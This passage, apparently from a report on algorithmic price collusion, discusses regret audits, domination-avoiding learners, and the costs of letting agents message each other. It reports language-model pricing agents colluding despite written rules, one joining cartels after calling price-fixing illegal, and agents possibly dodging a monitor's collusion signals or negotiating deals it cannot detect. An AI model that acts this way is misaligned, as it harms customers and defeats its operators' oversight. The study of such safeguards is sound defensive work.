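Suppose sellers A and B hold the cartel price for 100 days. A earns 15 a day, or 1,500. If A had charged the competitive price and B had not reacted, A would have earned 22 a day, or 2,200. A's regret is the difference, 700, so it fails the test. If both compete for 100 days, A earns 1,000, and charging the cartel price would have earned it only 400, so it has no regret and passes. The calculation ignores the price war that might have followed an undercut, because the test is meant to catch sellers that keep their prices high only to avoid a price war.

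An auditor has to know what other prices would have earned, so the algorithm occasionally tries other prices at random and logs the probability of each price and the resulting sales. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) removed an earlier requirement that every possible price have some chance of being chosen, so the test can be used on more algorithms.

Each seller can pass or fail the test independently of the others, and may use information the others also have. For example, hotels can all charge more on weekdays if they all know demand is higher then. The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the sellers communicated or whether a program understood what it was doing.

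The main weakness is that the auditor may not know a seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues give the example of two sellers whose products cost 0.10 and 0.20. Their competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and by colluding they could raise those prices to 0.60 and 0.66. But 0.60 is also the best price for a seller with a cost of 0.26 if its rival charges 0.66, so an auditor who could not rule out that cost would have to let the seller pass. Experiments in the refined study confirmed that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may miss prices above the competitive level. As a partial remedy, Hartline and colleagues suggest that marketplaces that supply pricing tools could log the costs sellers enter and check prices against them.

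The regret test can give strange results when agents exchange messages. Sol proposed a price floor and then undercut it by a cent, which was nearly the best response to its rivals' prices, so it would probably pass. The agents that kept to the floor would fail. Under the law on agreements, proposing the price would matter at least as much as keeping to it. A regret test can therefore supplement a ban on such proposals but can't replace it.

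### Learners that cannot collude

The result of the test also depends on the kind of regret it measures. External regret compares a seller's earnings with what one fixed price would have earned over the whole period. Calibrated regret compares the earnings from each price the seller used with what another price would have earned on the same days.

Suppose two shops, A and B, have no costs and charge whole-dollar prices. Two customers come each day and buy from the cheaper shop, or one from each if the prices are equal. Both shops charge $2 on five days and $10 on the sixth, so each earns $20. If A had charged $9 every day, it would have earned $18, all of it on the sixth day. If it had charged $2 every day, it would have earned $14. No fixed price beats $20, so A has no external regret. But A could have earned $18 instead of $10 on the sixth day by charging $9, and calibrated regret counts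 that missed gain.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, proved that having no external regret does not guarantee competition. In a market where every customer buys from one of two sellers whatever the price, learners that minimise only external regret can reach arbitrarily high prices. Learners of this type don't usually do so, and two standard ones that the researchers simulated settled at the competitive price.

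They also identified a class of learners, called domination-avoiding, that cannot collude with each other. Such a learner almost never chooses an action if another would have done better in nearly every past round. In the kettle shops' table, the competitive price earns more than the cartel price whatever the rival does, so a domination-avoiding learner would soon stop charging the cartel price.

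When there are many possible prices, the highest is always worse than some lower one, so both learners abandon it. Once neither uses it, the next highest becomes a bad choice too, and so on down. Nisan and Zerah proved that this continues almost to the competitive price in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues studied, where customers favour the cheaper seller but some still buy from the other. If the available prices are a cent apart, in the long run both sellers will be within two cents of the competitive price in almost every period. Learners that minimise calibrated regret belong to this class, which supports using calibrated regret in the audit.

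The theorem seems to cover some agents that exchange messages. Nisan and Zerah show that a learner still avoids dominated actions if it runs a separate copy of itself for each of a limited number of situations. A received message can be part of the situation. If the shops' agents could send only four symbols, each agent could keep a separate record of what its prices earned after receiving each one. Prices would still become competitive, whatever meanings the agents gave the symbols.

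It doesn't cover the agents that cause most concern. A Q-learner that gives weight to future profit can learn not to undercut because a price war would follow, even though undercutting pays better today. A domination-avoiding learner can't learn to give up profit now for more later. Nisan and Zerah accept that "sufficiently clever" agents will fall outside their class and be able to collude. Language-model agents told to maximise long-term profit are probably among them. Their emails also hardly ever repeat, so they would learn little from a separate record for each message.

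A law could require pricing programs to be domination-avoiding, but this would rule out some ordinary business decisions. For example, a new shop may sell kettles cheaply for a month to attract customers who will come back. Its low price is a mistake if judged only by that month's profit.

### Which precautions work?

If the claim is for negligence, a court needs to know what a careful operator, developer or platform would have done. The simplest precaution is to tell the agent not to collude. The January 2026 experiment in *Institutional AI* compared that instruction with no rules and with enforced rules, running each condition 90 times.

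The written rules prohibited collusion and dividing the market. The enforced rules came with a program that monitored quantities and market shares. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could reduce their penalties by returning to competition.

| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
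| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Written rules made almost no difference on average, though the effect varied by model. Grok-4 Fast's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement reduced the score for all six combinations of models. The enforcement program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so the agents were not simply obeying the rules they had read.

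The improvement in these scores may overstate the benefit to customers. The enforcement program checked for specialisation and concentrated market shares, and the researchers used the same two signs to score collusion. Agents could therefore improve their scores just by avoiding those signs. Profits fell by only 16%, and the fines themselves may account for some of that drop.

Garra tested three other precautions on the DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, which set prices instead of quantities. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced a seller's reported profit if prices stayed above the competitive level, based on the accumulated overcharge and the chance of detection. The third added another seller, bringing the total to three, that chose random prices around the old competitive level. Garra ran each combination of precaution and prompt seven times.

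| Precaution | Index with the profitability prompt | Runs above the competitive price | Index with the prompt that mentioned lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

The warning more than halved the index with the profitability prompt, but prices usually stayed above the competitive level. Deducting damages worked better, even though Garra did not tell the sellers about the formula and found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised it. The third seller had the largest effect, but a regulator can't easily add a competitor to every market, and an extra competitor would lower prices even without collusion.

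The two studies suggest that agents respond more reliably to changes in their profits than to instructions. An instruction not to fix prices is easy to give, so an owner who left it out would have trouble explaining why. But giving the instruction should not be a complete defence, because Fable 5 joined cartels after writing that price-fixing was illegal.

A fine that arrives years later won't affect the profit figures an agent sees today. To achieve what Garra did, the operator or developer would have to subtract the expected fine from the agent's profit as it went along. Garra could do this because the simulation's competitive price was known, but a kettle shop would have to guess it. Enforcement like that in *Institutional AI* would suit a marketplace better than a shop, because it depends on seeing every seller's sales.

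Both studies prevented agents from messaging each other, and *Institutional AI* leaves explicit communication between firms to future work. It is therefore uncertain whether the same penalties would end an agreement two agents had negotiated, or just lead them to negotiate one the monitoring program couldn't recognise.

### What it costs to keep agents from talking

The marketplace could close its chat, but the shops would then lose the shared deliveries. Suppose these save customers $1 an order and a price agreement costs them $6. If closing the chat prevented every agreement, customers would gain only if more than one in six pairs of shops would otherwise have colluded. But agents can also raise prices without messaging each other, as Han and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers did. If closing the chat prevented only half of the $6 increase, customers would gain only if more than one in three pairs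 would otherwise have colluded.

Blocking the word "price" would be cheaper but would stop some lawful deals. A shop that has ordered too many kettles may want to sell a few boxes to a competitor, and its agent can't do that without naming a price. The marketplace could allow offers for specific goods and block proposals about what to charge customers, but a filter would sometimes confuse the two.

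An owner could also use two agents, one to set prices and another to arrange deliveries. If the delivery agent has no access to the shop's pricing plans and can't pass messages to the pricing agent, it can't reveal those plans or act on a rival's proposal about prices. The shop would lose a little flexibility, since the pricing agent couldn't lower the price of a kettle on days when a shared van made it cheaper to deliver.
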